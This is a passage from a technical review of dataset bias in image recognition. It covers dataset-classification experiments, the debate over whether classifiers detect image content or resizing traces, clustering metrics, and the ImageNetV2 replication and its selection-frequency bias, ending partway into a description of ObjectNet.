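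Liu and He take the results as a sign that the network learns "semantic patterns", meaning patterns in what the images show. The controls prove only that the network found regularities that hold across a whole dataset, and those could be trivial. If every picture in one dataset had a copyright mark in the corner, like the mark on horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, the network would learn the mark, and more data would help it do so. Accuracy on the pseudo-datasets would still be at chance because all three would have the mark.

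### Corrupted images

Liu and He therefore tested for what they call low-level signatures, such as the blocky traces of JPEG compression or a reduced range of colours. They corrupted all the images in the same way, then trained and tested a new network on the corrupted images. The table gives accuracy on YCD in percent.

| Damage to every image | Milder | Stronger |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes of colour | 81.1 | 80.2 |
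| Random noise | 77.3 | 75.1 |
| Blur | 80.9 | 78.1 |
| Lower resolution (64 × 64 or 32 × 32 pixels) | 78.4 | 68.4 |

Accuracy fell in every case but stayed far above chance. Liu and He conclude that the networks go beyond low-level cues.

However, a corruption can only rule out the cues it destroys. Changing the colours disrupts a colour signature but leaves compression traces largely intact, while blur does roughly the reverse. The researchers applied one kind of corruption at a time, so a network deprived of one cue could have switched to another. The lowest result, 68.4% at 32 × 32 pixels, is the most convincing because an image that small has little room for fine traces. It retains mainly colour and layout, which are at least related to the subject of the picture.

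An image's original size can also hint at which dataset it came from. Liu and He scaled every test image to 256 pixels on its shorter side and cropped it to the central 224 × 224 pixels, so the network had no direct access to the original size. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, object that scaling leaves traces of the original size that survive this kind of damage.

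### What the learned features contain

To further test what networks learn from naming datasets, Liu and He froze the trained networks and fitted a linear probe on their features to sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories. With features from a network trained on YCD, the probe was right 27.7% of the time. Adding WIT to the naming task raised this to 34.2%, then adding LAION left it unchanged, and adding ImageNet as well raised it to 34.8%. Features from a network with random weights gave 6.7%.

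So a network trained to name datasets, without any object labels, also learns features that help distinguish, say, a dog from a lorry. This is the study's best evidence that the datasets differ in content and that the network picked up some of the difference, but it is not conclusive. Random weights are a weak comparison, because training on photographs for almost any purpose is likely to produce useful detectors of edges and textures. A stronger comparison would be a network trained to recognise only processing traces, such as the level of compression, but the study doesn't include one. The probe also can't show how much of the 84.7% accuracy came from the content it detects.

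The features are also much weaker than those from MAE and MoCo v3, two common methods for training networks without labels. Those methods reached 68.0% and 76.7% on the same ImageNet test.

Liu and He also ran the probe in the other direction, using features from MAE, which trains a network to fill in hidden patches of an image. They froze an MAE network trained only on ImageNet and fitted a linear probe to name the dataset each YCD image came from. The probe reached 76.2% accuracy. With an MAE network trained on the YCD images without source labels, it reached 78.4%, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design trained fully on the naming task. Tommasi and colleagues had found something similar with DeCAF features in 2015. General-purpose features contain information about an image's source even when the network is not trained to identify it, so models built on those features could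 use it.

### How well people play

Liu and He asked 20 volunteers, all researchers with a background in machine learning, to sort 100 YCD images each. The volunteers could browse the labelled training images and had no time limit. Their mean accuracy was 45.4% and the median was 44%. Eleven people scored between 40% and 45%, seven between 45% and 50%, and two above 50%. With 100 images per person, luck alone would produce about that much spread, so the scores don't suggest that anyone was unusually good at the task. The 14 volunteers who had worked in computer vision did no better on average than the other six.

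These scores can't be compared with the 75% of the 2011 players, who saw three distinctive images at a time.

The volunteers described the cues they had used. For YFCC, six mentioned people, three mentioned scenery and two mentioned high resolution. Others mentioned natural light, weddings, sport and clutter. For DataComp, they named white backgrounds (three people), single items, products, text and advertisements. Their cues for CC were vaguer and sometimes contradictory. They included cartoons, logos, products and low resolution, as well as realistic everyday images.

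Many of these cues fit the way the teams collected the pictures. Flickr users upload photos of holidays and weddings, while much of the web consists of shops. Liu and He dismiss some of the cues as not meaningful because all three datasets contain pictures of people. That seems too strict, since a cue can be useful without being exclusive to one dataset. If people appear more often in YFCC, then YFCC is a reasonable guess for a picture with people in it.

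The volunteers scored 45.4% and the network 84.7%. Saleknia and Sabokrou find it suspicious that even a network with 7,000 parameters easily beat the volunteers. Part of the gap is surely due to practice, since that small network had trained on 3 million labelled images, while the volunteers had browsed for as long as they liked. The 84.7% score also surprised some experts less than it surprised Liu and He. Before seeing the results, nine of the computer-vision researchers estimated what a network would achieve, and seven of them said 80% or 90%.

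### A cross-dataset test without labels

The 2011 work also trained a car classifier on one dataset and tested it on the rest. The six datasets here share no set of labels, so Liu and He used MoCo v3 as a substitute task. MoCo v3 makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to match each copy with its partner among copies of many other images. The loss measures how badly the network does this, so lower is better. The table gives the loss on held-out images, in the same layout as the 2011 table.

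| Trained on | DataComp | LAION | CC | ImageNet | WIT | YFCC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DataComp | **1.772** | 1.801 | 1.891 | 2.023 | 2.161 | 2.216 | 1.977 |
| LAION | 1.787 | **1.779** | 1.902 | 2.097 | 2.236 | 2.332 | 2.022 |
| CC | 1.885 | 1.874 | **1.759** | 1.970 | 2.012 | 1.971 | 1.912 |
| ImageNet | 2.040 | 2.233 | 2.077 | **1.742** | 2.157 | 1.941 | 2.032 |
| WIT | 2.238 | 2.288 | 2.059 | 2.004 | **1.742** | 1.969 | 2.050 |
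| YFCC | 2.668 | 2.764 | 2.202 | 2.026 | 2.083 | **1.761** | 2.251 |
| Equal mix of all six | 1.822 | 1.847 | 1.841 | 1.860 | 1.915 | 1.940 | 1.871 |

Here too, the safest comparisons are within a column. On DataComp images, the network trained on DataComp has a loss of 1.772. The loss is almost the same for the network trained on LAION (1.787) and slightly higher for CC (1.885), then rises to 2.040 for ImageNet, 2.238 for WIT and 2.668 for YFCC. In every column, the network trained on the same dataset has the lowest loss.

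The datasets rank in the same order in the DataComp column as in the naming game. When a third dataset was added to DataComp and LAION, accuracy in the naming game was lowest with CC, followed by ImageNet, WIT and YFCC. The datasets that were harder to tell from this pair also prepared a network better for DataComp. Tommasi and colleagues had found cases where the naming game predicted little about performance across datasets. The two tests agree here, but four datasets are a small sample.

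However, the distance between two datasets depends on which one the network was trained on. A network trained on YFCC does very badly on DataComp images (2.668), while one trained on DataComp does less badly on YFCC images (2.216, against 1.761 for the network trained on YFCC). Training on YFCC gives by far the worst average of the six, despite the dataset's careful match to Flickr as a whole. Training on CC gives the best average of any single dataset, although CC is one of the two smallest collections.

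The equal mix used a sixth of the images from each dataset, which kept the total the same, and it had the best average, 1.871. Liu and He suggest that combining datasets may be a simple way to reduce bias. However, the mix did worse than the home dataset in every column, and on DataComp and LAION images it also did worse than the other dataset in that pair. More importantly, the mix included images from every dataset in the test, and its good average could be due only to that. Khosla and colleagues held out one dataset entirely in 2012, which is a better test of how a model will do on images from a new source.

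Liu and He repeated the test with MAE, where the loss measures errors in filling in hidden patches of an image. The pattern was the same but much weaker. On DataComp images, training on DataComp, on LAION or on the mix gave the same loss to three decimal places (0.306), and training on YFCC gave 0.320. The test images affected the loss far more than the training images. Every network had a loss of at least 0.419 on YFCC, presumably because a cluttered holiday photograph is harder to fill in than a product on a white background.

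These losses confirm that a network does best on the kind of pictures it trained on, but they don't measure how much worse a practical system would perform. No formula converts a rise in loss from 1.772 to 2.668 into a number of missed cars, so the figures aren't comparable with the 48% average drop of 2011.

### Whether dataset bias has eased since 2011

Liu and He write that the naming game has become "way easier" with today's networks, and that "in this sense" the issue of dataset bias "has not been relieved". The results support this claim well if it means that a modern network can still find and exploit large differences between collections. A network pre-trained on one of these collections is likely to fit that collection best.

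The results don't support the stronger claim that datasets are as biased as they were in 2011. The 39% accuracy in 2011 came from a linear classifier on 12 datasets, with a thousandth as many training images from each. The number of datasets, the method and the amount of training data changed along with the datasets themselves, so comparing 39% with 84.7% can't show whether the data got better or worse.

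The accuracy Liu and He measured depended heavily on the method. With 10,000 images from each of the same three datasets and no augmentation, accuracy was 43.2%, only about 10 points above chance. From that result alone, a researcher might have concluded that dataset bias was nearly solved.

Measuring a trend would require running the same classifier, with the same number of images, on old and new datasets. The study allows a small comparison of this kind because ImageNet was already in the 2011 tests. Excluding the four combinations that contain both DataComp and LAION, accuracy averages 88.8% for the nine combinations that include ImageNet and 84.8% for the seven made up only of newer datasets. The lower average for newer datasets may be a sign of some progress, but ImageNet is only one old dataset, and its makers searched for pictures category by category, which may set it apart more than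 its age does.

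## What a dataset classifier detects: image content or traces of processing

A network that correctly identifies the source dataset of 84.7% of YCD images could be using differences in semantic content, meaning the objects, scenes and actions shown. It could also be using processing traces, which are marks that resizing, compression or the camera leaves in the pixels regardless of what an image shows. Liu and He favoured the content explanation, but their corruption tests could rule out only some kinds of trace. Two later studies of the same three datasets reached nearly opposite conclusions.

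### Removing parts of the picture

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, removed most of the information from each picture and trained a new network to name the dataset from what was left. The set-up was almost the same as in Zhuang Liu's study with He, but training was much shorter, so accuracy on the original images was lower, at 82.0%. The table shows the main results on YCD, where random guessing gives 33.3% accuracy.

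| What the classifier received | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0 |
| Fine detail only, in grey | 79.2 |
| Images rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4 |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2 |
| Depth maps | 73.1 |
| Edges | 71.0 |
| Coarse structure only, in grey | 70.4 |
| Segmentation maps | 69.8 |
| Long captions | 66.1 |
| Short captions | 63.8 |
| Labelled boxes around objects | 61.9 |
| New images generated from the short captions | 58.1 |
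| Pixels in random order | 52.2 |
| One flat colour, the image's average | 48.5 |

A segmentation map replaces each pixel with a colour that stands for one of 150 classes, such as wall or sky. A depth map records the estimated distance to each part of the scene. An object detector drew boxes around objects and labelled them from a list of 1,203 classes. LLaVA 1.5, a multimodal model, wrote the captions, and a text network predicted the dataset from the captions alone. The image generator SDXL-Turbo made a new picture from each short caption.

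Zeng and colleagues concluded that the datasets differ substantially in content and object shape. They thought processing traces mattered less, mainly because of their test with an autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to fewer numbers and then rebuilds it. Rebuilding should remove many compression marks, yet the classifier's accuracy was less than five percentage points lower on the rebuilt images. A rebuilt image can still be soft or sharp, though, so this test doesn't rule out every trace.

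Several other rows are just as ambiguous. Fine detail alone is almost enough to identify the dataset, but it includes object outlines and textures as well as processing traces. Cutting the images into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and shuffling the squares lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 80.2%. A network can still recognise leaves or lettering within a square, but it can also detect how sharp the picture is.

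The flat colours are informative mostly because YFCC photographs are darker. CC and DataComp have similar average colours, and the classifier often confused them.

In another test, the researchers trained a separate image generator on each dataset. A classifier correctly identified which generator had made 77.6% of the images, so the generators had reproduced much of what sets the datasets apart. A model trained on synthetic images may therefore learn the biases of the dataset behind them. But the test doesn't show whether the classifier detects content or traces of processing, because a generator can learn to copy softness as well as subject matter.

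### What the three datasets show

Zeng and colleagues also looked for specific differences in content. They used a recognition model to find the main ImageNet category in each picture and guessed the dataset in which that category was most common. This rule was right 50.4% of the time. A model that weighed the presence or absence of many objects was right between 52.0% and 52.4% of the time, depending on which of three lists of objects it used.

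*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* lists the objects most concentrated in each dataset. These include traffic lights, kites, unicycles and streetlights for YFCC; gowns, jigsaw puzzles, armchairs and pillows for CC; and sunscreen, face powder, binders and bottle caps for DataComp. The YFCC list also includes nematode worms, probably because the recognition model made a mistake. Any analysis of this kind depends on how well such a model works on each dataset, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

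On average, YFCC images contain the most kinds of object and DataComp images contain the fewest. Zeng and colleagues suggest that DataComp's count is low because its filters selected images resembling ImageNet's, and these usually show one main object. The CLIP filter may also have favoured images that contain text.

To describe the differences in words, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o 120 long captions from each dataset, labelled only as distributions 1, 2 and 3. It then identified which dataset new captions came from with 52.9% accuracy. It described YFCC as outdoor scenes, busy streets and groups of people, and DataComp as single objects on plain backgrounds, often product pictures. CC fell in between, with furnished rooms and clothing as well as weddings and concerts. Two other language models produced similar summaries.

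To check the summaries, the researchers asked LLaVA yes-or-no questions about the images themselves, such as whether the background was white, and the answers supported the summaries. LLaVA had also written the captions, so it could have repeated its own errors, but the volunteers in Liu and He's study had independently mentioned white backgrounds for DataComp, and had mentioned people and scenery for YFCC.

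The network trained on the original images was more accurate for kinds of object that are concentrated in one dataset. It may have used the objects themselves, or something that correlates with them. For example, if sunscreen bottles mostly appeared in small shop pictures, a network that had learned to detect small pictures would show the same pattern.

### How resizing leaves a trace

Software has to enlarge or shrink almost every image to fit the networks' input of 224 by 224 pixels, and the result depends on the image's original size.

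When software enlarges an image, it has to fill in new pixels, usually by averaging nearby ones. A row with brightness values 10, 20 and 40 might become 10, 15, 20, 30, 40. Every second value is now exactly halfway between its neighbours, a regularity that rarely occurs in an untouched photograph. Popescu and Farid (2005) showed that a program can detect such patterns in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling*. They wanted to expose forged photographs, since a forger who pastes in an object often has to scale or rotate it first.

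*Detection and Localization of Image Forgeries using Resampling Features and Deep Learning* (2017) describes a method that estimates, for each pixel, the probability that it is a weighted sum of the pixels around it. In a resized image, these probabilities rise and fall at regular intervals, producing peaks in a frequency analysis. The spacing of this pattern is related to the scaling factor, so it can indicate how much the image was enlarged.

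Sharpness is a simpler clue. Enlarging a thumbnail from 100 pixels wide to 224 adds no detail, so the result looks soft, while a photograph shrunk from 1,000 pixels wide to 224 still has plenty of detail. The two files have the same dimensions, but a network could tell them apart without recognising anything in them.

Networks use traces of this kind when doing so helps with a task. JPEG files store an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, which leave a faint grid, and rotating the photograph also rotates the grid. *Image Rotation Angle Estimation* (2026) describes a network trained to estimate how far a photograph had been rotated. Its error was 2.84° on the ordinary test images and 24.45° after the researchers saved the same images as JPEGs, which added a new, upright grid. About three quarters of its answers were then within 2° of a multiple of 90°, as they would be if the network was relying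 on the grid instead of the scene.

### Evidence that dataset classifiers respond to image size

Saleknia and Sabokrou argued in April 2026 that an image's original size is the main cue in dataset classification. They measured size as the average of an image's height and width and found clear differences between the datasets in YCD. Most images around 100 pixels came from DataComp, while CC was the most common source around 640 pixels. YFCC's images fell within a narrow range of sizes.

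They took three networks pretrained on ImageNet, trained them on 10,000 images per dataset, and reached 84.2%, 85.0% and 86.5% accuracy. Most errors occurred at image sizes where the datasets overlap. This fits their explanation, but size and content are probably related, since a very small picture on the web is more likely to be a logo or a product than a landscape. They also note that DataComp and LAION, which networks often confuse, have similar image sizes, but the content of those two should be similar as well.

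To separate size from content, the researchers generated textures that showed no objects or scenes and gave them to the trained networks. The three networks assigned 808, 746 and 831 of 1,000 textures measuring 100 by 100 pixels to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, the most common answer changed to CC, with 510, 493 and 571 of 1,000 textures.

This is their best evidence, because a preference for DataComp whenever a picture looks artificial wouldn't explain why the answer changed with size. But it doesn't show how much the networks rely on size for ordinary photographs. A texture contains little else they could use, and a network that normally relies on objects might use sharpness when there are none.

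In the second experiment, the researchers added a step to the resizing, shrinking every image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarging it to 224, so that all images went through the same final enlargement. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 70.9% for the first network, from 86.5% to 68.4% for the second and from 85.0% to 71.6% for the third.

The extra step weakens the traces of original size, but it also removes small objects and lettering, so the researchers can't attribute the whole drop to traces. They also don't make clear whether they retrained the networks on the altered images. If they didn't, some of the drop may have come from unfamiliar blur. Liu and He, who did retrain, still got 78.4% at the lower resolution of 64 by 64 pixels, but they had a hundred times as many training images. In both studies, accuracy stayed at least twice as high as chance.

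In the third experiment, Saleknia and Sabokrou resized each image to 224 by 224 pixels, resized it back, and took the difference between the result and the original. Networks trained only on these differences, which they call residual images, scored 88.5%, 89.4% and 88.9%, better than the same networks trained on the images themselves.

They describe the residuals as distortions caused purely by resizing. But the residuals also contain the fine detail an image loses when it shrinks, including the outlines of objects, and edges alone were enough for 71.0% accuracy in the 2024 study. Original size is a plausible explanation for the surprising rise in accuracy, since an image close to 224 pixels loses almost nothing and leaves a nearly blank residual, while a large photograph leaves a detailed one. Subtraction therefore makes the original size easier to detect than in an ordinary image. The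 experiment shows that this cue is available and strong, but a network trained on ordinary images might not use it to the same extent.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also argue that Liu and He's accuracy rises with more training images because the network learns the distribution of image sizes in each dataset more accurately. But in their own measurements, a sample of 2,000 CC images already matched the full distribution almost perfectly, whereas Liu and He's accuracy was still rising between 10,000 and 1 million images per dataset. The explanation remains possible, because learning to detect size from pixels may take more examples than estimating a distribution does, but there is little evidence for it.

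### Content that image size cannot easily explain

If a network can detect original size so easily, size may also have affected the results on the stripped-down images. Zeng and colleagues made most of their maps before scaling the images to the network's input size. Edges in these maps are lines of roughly fixed width in pixels, so they become thicker when a map of a thumbnail is enlarged and thinner when a map of a large photograph is shrunk. A network could therefore estimate the original size from the thickness of the lines.

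The outlines of objects have the same weakness, and the boundaries in the segmentation and depth maps may have it to a lesser degree. The boxes and their printed labels could also reveal the image size if the software drew them at a fixed width. These results are therefore weaker evidence of content than they seem. In particular, the higher scores for outlines and depth than for segmentation maps don't prove that the datasets differ more in shapes than in subjects.

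The captions avoid the problem because they contain no pixels. A text network still identified the right dataset for 63.8% of the short captions and 66.1% of the long ones. The captions could carry a little information about image size, for instance if LLaVA called a picture blurry or missed small objects in a thumbnail. This is unlikely to explain accuracy more than 30 points above chance, especially since the captions describe such different subjects across datasets.

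The images generated from the captions support this. One generator made all of them, so any traces it left should be the same for all three datasets. A classifier still identified the source dataset of 58.1% of the images. This is lower than the accuracy on the captions, as expected, because the generator received only the caption of each original image.

A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, so these figures are closer to a minimum for what content can reveal than to an estimate of it. The test on coarse structure also suggests that content helps identify the dataset. Accuracy was still 70.4% even though the images had no colour and the filter had removed the detail in which small and large originals differ most. This test separates content from processing less well than the captions do, because the compression blocks in a very small image are large enough to survive the filter.

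### Clustering without dataset labels

Saleknia and Sabokrou object to any method that trains a classifier on dataset labels. They compare suppressing one processing trace after another to playing Whac-A-Mole, because training still rewards the classifier for using any cue that remains.

Their alternative treats an image as a combination of semantic content and everything else, and defines semantic bias as how well one could tell datasets apart using the content alone. Nobody can observe content separately from pixels, so they approximate it with features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels on 142 million images. It is trained to make the features of differently cropped and altered copies of an image as similar as possible, which should make the features less sensitive to resolution.

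The researchers reduced each image's features to 20 numbers with UMAP, a method designed to keep similar images close together. They then divided the images into three clusters with k-means. This algorithm places three centres among the images, then repeatedly assigns each image to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its images. It does not use the dataset labels.

They compared the clusters with the datasets in two ways. Clustering accuracy pairs each cluster with a different dataset, in whichever way gives the most matches, and counts the share of images that match. Normalized mutual information (NMI) measures how much a cluster reveals about the dataset:

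NMI = 2 × I(C, D) / (H(C) + H(D))

Here H(D) is the entropy of the dataset labels, the uncertainty in bits about an image's source, and H(C) is the entropy of the cluster labels. The mutual information, I(C, D), is how much knowing the cluster reduces uncertainty about the source. An NMI of 0 means the cluster gives no information about the source, and 100% means the clusters and datasets coincide.

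On YCD, the clustering accuracy was 46.95% and the NMI was 6.6%. The same procedure reached an accuracy of 81.8% and an NMI of 88.7% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of ten kinds of object. Larger versions of DINOv2 gave about 46% accuracy on YCD, and two other clustering algorithms gave 44.5% and 47.1%. Without UMAP, accuracy was 40.0%. With two to ten clusters, the NMI stayed between 6.3% and 9.0%.

The result is stable, and Saleknia and Sabokrou conclude that the high separability found by classifiers "largely vanishes" when the labels are removed. They call the accuracy near chance, but this exaggerates the drop, since the accuracy is still almost 14 points above the chance level of 33.3%.

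They also examined the images whose cluster matched their dataset. The CC images mostly showed people, clothing and interiors, the DataComp images were commercial pictures of objects, and the YFCC images were outdoor views. CLIP assigned 84% to 86% of each group to the expected theme. These percentages don't measure how common the themes are in the datasets, because the researchers selected images that clustered together and then chose the themes by looking at those images. Still, the themes broadly agree with what Zeng and colleagues found.

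In a further test, meant to show that clustering ignores resolution, the researchers enlarged DataComp images with a super-resolution network, which adds plausible detail while keeping the content the same. A linear probe on the DINOv2 features distinguished originals from enlarged copies with 76.6% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Clustering scored 50.01%, with an NMI of zero.

The probe's success shows that DINOv2 features contain processing traces. Another probe on the same features correctly identified the source of 66.9% of YCD images, and some of that accuracy could therefore have come from traces. The result is less reassuring about clustering than Saleknia and Sabokrou suggest, because clustering completely missed a difference that a simple probe could find in the features. K-means groups images by whatever varies most among them, so it can miss differences in content as well as in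 processing.

### Why weak clustering can hide different content

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose two datasets contain 100 images each and cover the same three subjects in different proportions.

| | People | Products | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Dataset B | 20 | 30 | 50 |

Someone who knows only an image's subject should guess A for people, B for landscapes, and at random for products. Of 100 images from dataset A, that gives 50 correct answers on people and about 15 on products. The result is the same for dataset B, so guessing from content alone is correct 65% of the time.

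The NMI between subject and source is nevertheless small. Before we know the subject, the uncertainty about the source is 1 bit. For a product it stays at 1 bit, because products are equally common in both datasets. For a picture of people, the odds are 50 to 20 in favour of A, which leaves 0.863 bits, and landscapes leave the same amount in favour of B. People and landscapes make up 70% of the images, so the average uncertainty left is

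0.7 × 0.863 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.904 bits

Knowing the subject removes only 0.096 bits of uncertainty. The entropy of the subjects is 1.581 bits, so the normalized mutual information (NMI) is 2 × 0.096 / (1 + 1.581), or about 7%.

Clustering can do even worse. If products on white backgrounds look very different from everything else, k-means with two clusters may put the products in one and the people and landscapes in the other. Each cluster is then half A and half B, so clustering accuracy is 50% and the NMI is zero. Separating people from everything else in the same datasets would have given an accuracy of 65%.

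By Saleknia and Sabokrou's definition, the semantic bias in this example is the 65% accuracy that content makes possible, yet clustering could miss it entirely. Using more clusters would help to separate the subjects, but the NMI would still be about 7%. YCD's datasets might therefore have a low NMI at every number of clusters because they mix similar subjects in different proportions, so the low NMI doesn't prove that their content is nearly the same.

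The good results on CIFAR-10 don't remove this objection. Each CIFAR-10 label stands for one kind of object, so a sensible grouping by content should match the labels. A web-scale dataset mixes thousands of subjects, many of which also appear in the other datasets.

NMI also gives lower scores than accuracy for the same predictions. A classifier that correctly named the source of 82% of YCD images and spread its errors evenly would have an NMI of only about 46%. Comparing an NMI of 6.6% with an accuracy of 82% therefore exaggerates the gap between the methods.

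### How much each cue contributes

Zeng and colleagues use captions to show that the three datasets differ enough in content to identify the source of roughly two thirds of the images. Saleknia and Sabokrou use textures to show that networks trained on these datasets respond to an image's original size. The same network can use both cues, and neither study measures how much each contributes to its accuracy.

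Subtracting one score from another won't provide that measurement, because the cues overlap. If product pictures from DataComp also tend to be small, a network that loses one cue can use the other. Zeng and colleagues saw a similar overlap when they gave a network two kinds of stripped-down image at once. Its accuracy was 61.5% with labelled boxes, 73.1% with outlines, and still 73.1% with both. Boxes and shuffled pixels overlapped less. Accuracy was 61.5% with boxes, 52.2% with shuffled pixels, and 68.9% with both.

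A better experiment would compare only images with the same original dimensions, so that size could not identify the dataset. Researchers could also train a classifier only on each image's height and width, to measure how accurately size alone identifies the dataset. Saleknia and Sabokrou report neither test. Zeng and colleagues shrank images whose shorter side was over 500 pixels and found little effect on accuracy, but this left the small images unchanged, and it is among these that DataComp differs most from the other datasets.

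As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a reply to Saleknia and Sabokrou or independently replicated their experiments. Their evidence does not establish their claim that resolution is the primary cue, but it gives anyone who reports a high dataset-classification score good reason to check the sizes of the original files.

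## ImageNet collected a second time

A biased dataset can still be a useful benchmark if the models that do better on it also do better elsewhere. Whether this is true matters most for ImageNet, because researchers have long judged image classifiers mainly by their accuracy on its 50,000 validation images, which cover 1,000 categories.

A rising score could mislead in two ways. A model might exploit biases that run through the whole of ImageNet, or it might suit only those 50,000 images, because teams tested on them for years and kept whatever raised the score. The second problem is called adaptive overfitting. The cross-dataset tests of 2011 could not detect it separately because they also changed the source and style of the pictures. Collecting new pictures in the same way as the old ones allows a more controlled test.

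### How ImageNetV2 was made

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran this test in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* They searched Flickr as ImageNet's makers had, and used only photographs uploaded around the same time as ImageNet's, so that the cars and phones wouldn't be newer models. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures with the definition of one category, and ticked the pictures that belonged to it. At least ten workers saw each picture, and the share who ticked it is called its selection frequency.

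Pictures that nearly everyone ticks tend to be easy for models too, so the new set needed the same mix of selection frequencies as the old one. The researchers put some original ImageNet pictures in the grids to estimate that mix. If 30% of ImageNet's goldfish had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, then three of the ten new goldfish should as well. The researchers then checked by hand for wrong labels. The finished dataset, ImageNetV2, has ten pictures in each of 1,000 categories.

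The table shows six of the models they tested. Accuracy is the percentage of pictures for which a model's first answer matches the label.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop (points) | Rank on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1, 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4, 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21, 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43, 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64, 64 |
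| Fisher vectors | 35.1 | 24.1 | 11.0 | 65, 65 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, far more than chance could explain, since the margin of error with 10,000 pictures is about one point. Yet the models' ranking hardly changed, and the few swaps near the top were between models whose original scores were almost equal.

### Why the ranking speaks against overfitting

A straight line describes the results well:

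new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

PNASNet's lead over VGG-19 grew from 8.7 points on the old test pictures to 10.3 points on ImageNetV2. Adaptive overfitting should shrink such leads and produce a slope below 1, because later models came after more rounds of tuning on the old pictures, so more of their apparent progress should be specific to those pictures. If tuning had produced the whole 8.7-point lead, the two models would have tied on ImageNetV2.

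The same researchers also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a benchmark with ten kinds of object. Models for CIFAR-10 take less compute to train, and teams have probably tuned them more. The slope was 1.69, so there was no sign of overfitting there either.

This test would not detect overfitting if reusing the test set inflated every model's score by the same amount, because all the scores would drop equally and the models would keep their order. Ruling that out would require images that ImageNet's makers had set aside at the start and kept hidden, and Recht and colleagues knew of none.

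They thought it more likely that the new pictures were slightly harder. To show how much the choice of pictures matters, they drew two more test sets from the same Flickr pool. On the ten pictures per category with the highest selection frequency, models scored an average of 2.1 points higher than on ImageNet. On pictures with a frequency of at least 0.7, they scored 3.2 points lower, and on the matched set, 11.8 points lower. All three sets had correct labels, but average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the highest and lowest.

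The puzzle was that the matched set should not have been harder at all. Its average selection frequency was 0.73, against 0.71 for ImageNet.

### How noise made the new pictures harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) offered a solution in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. A selection frequency based on ten workers is only an estimate of how often people in general would tick the picture. The errors in this estimate average out for any one picture, but not for pictures chosen because of their scores.

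An invented example shows why. Suppose workers tick a clear picture 90% of the time and a doubtful one 60% of the time. ImageNet's makers have already filtered their pictures, so 800 in every 1,000 are clear and 200 are doubtful. In the new pool from Flickr, 200 in every 1,000 are clear and 800 are doubtful. Ten workers look at each picture. The probability that exactly eight of them tick it is 19.4% for a clear picture and 12.1% for a doubtful one.

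| Pictures with exactly eight ticks, per 1,000 | Clear | Doubtful | Share that are clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 155 | 24 | 87% |
| Flickr pool | 39 | 97 | 29% |

A researcher who matches an ImageNet picture with eight ticks to a Flickr picture with eight ticks will usually match a clear picture to a doubtful one, because most Flickr pictures with that score got that many ticks by chance.

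Matching every score from zero to ten in this way gives a new set in which 54% of the pictures are clear, instead of the intended 80%. If a model is right on 90% of clear pictures and 50% of doubtful ones, its accuracy falls from 82% to 72% without any overfitting. The recorded selection frequencies still match perfectly, so finding the mistake requires a new group of workers to judge the pictures.

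Engstrom and colleagues worked out a simple model of the effect, in which the new set is a blend of the intended pictures and the unfiltered pool:

share as intended = n / (n + c)

Here n is the number of workers per picture, and c depends on how selection frequencies are spread in the pool. With c = 4, as in their illustration, ten workers give a set that is 71% as intended and 29% like the raw pool, and 40 workers raise the intended share to 91%. The bias shrinks as n grows but never disappears. The formula holds only for one assumed family of distributions, so these percentages don't describe ImageNetV2.

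To measure the real effect, the researchers showed each picture from both datasets to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, so the new pictures were harder for people to identify. Both averages are higher than the ones Recht and colleagues found, partly because this team paid more and admitted only workers with good records. But differences in working conditions can't explain the whole result, because the bias also appears in the original data. When the team matched pictures using five of the original workers and checked them against the remaining workers, the first group's average was 2 to 3 points too high. When they repeated the matching with five workers instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as the noise explanation predicts.

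They then estimated how models would score if ImageNetV2 had ImageNet's true mix of selection frequencies. Using the new measurements to give easier pictures more weight reduced the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Estimates from 40 workers are still somewhat noisy, and correcting for this with the jackknife, a standard method, reduced the drop to 4.6 points. With a fuller statistical model of the noise, the drop was 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5, which leaves roughly 30% of the original drop unexplained.

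Some of the remainder may come from a bias that the correction doesn't cover. Both the original workers and the new ones approved ImageNet's pictures, while only the new workers approved ImageNetV2's. Overfitting or real differences between the two sets of photographs could also account for part of the remainder.

Both teams agree that models do worse on pictures that fewer annotators tick, but they disagree about why ImageNetV2 has more of these pictures. Recht and colleagues suspected small differences in how people annotated the pictures, while Engstrom and colleagues showed that most of the drop in accuracy would occur even if the annotation were identical. ImageNetV2 is therefore weak evidence that models fail on new pictures of equal difficulty.

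### ObjectNet: photographs taken to instructions

ImageNetV2 was meant to resemble ImageNet, whereas Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) designed *ObjectNet* to remove some of ImageNet's regularities, such as chairs that nearly always stand upright in a furnished room. They paid 5,982 people to photograph objects at home. An app told each person which object to find, which of four rooms to put it in, which of 50 ways to turn it, and which of three angles to photograph it from. It chose these conditions at random and showed the pose with an animated box instead of an example photograph, which might have influenced which chair or teapot people picked.

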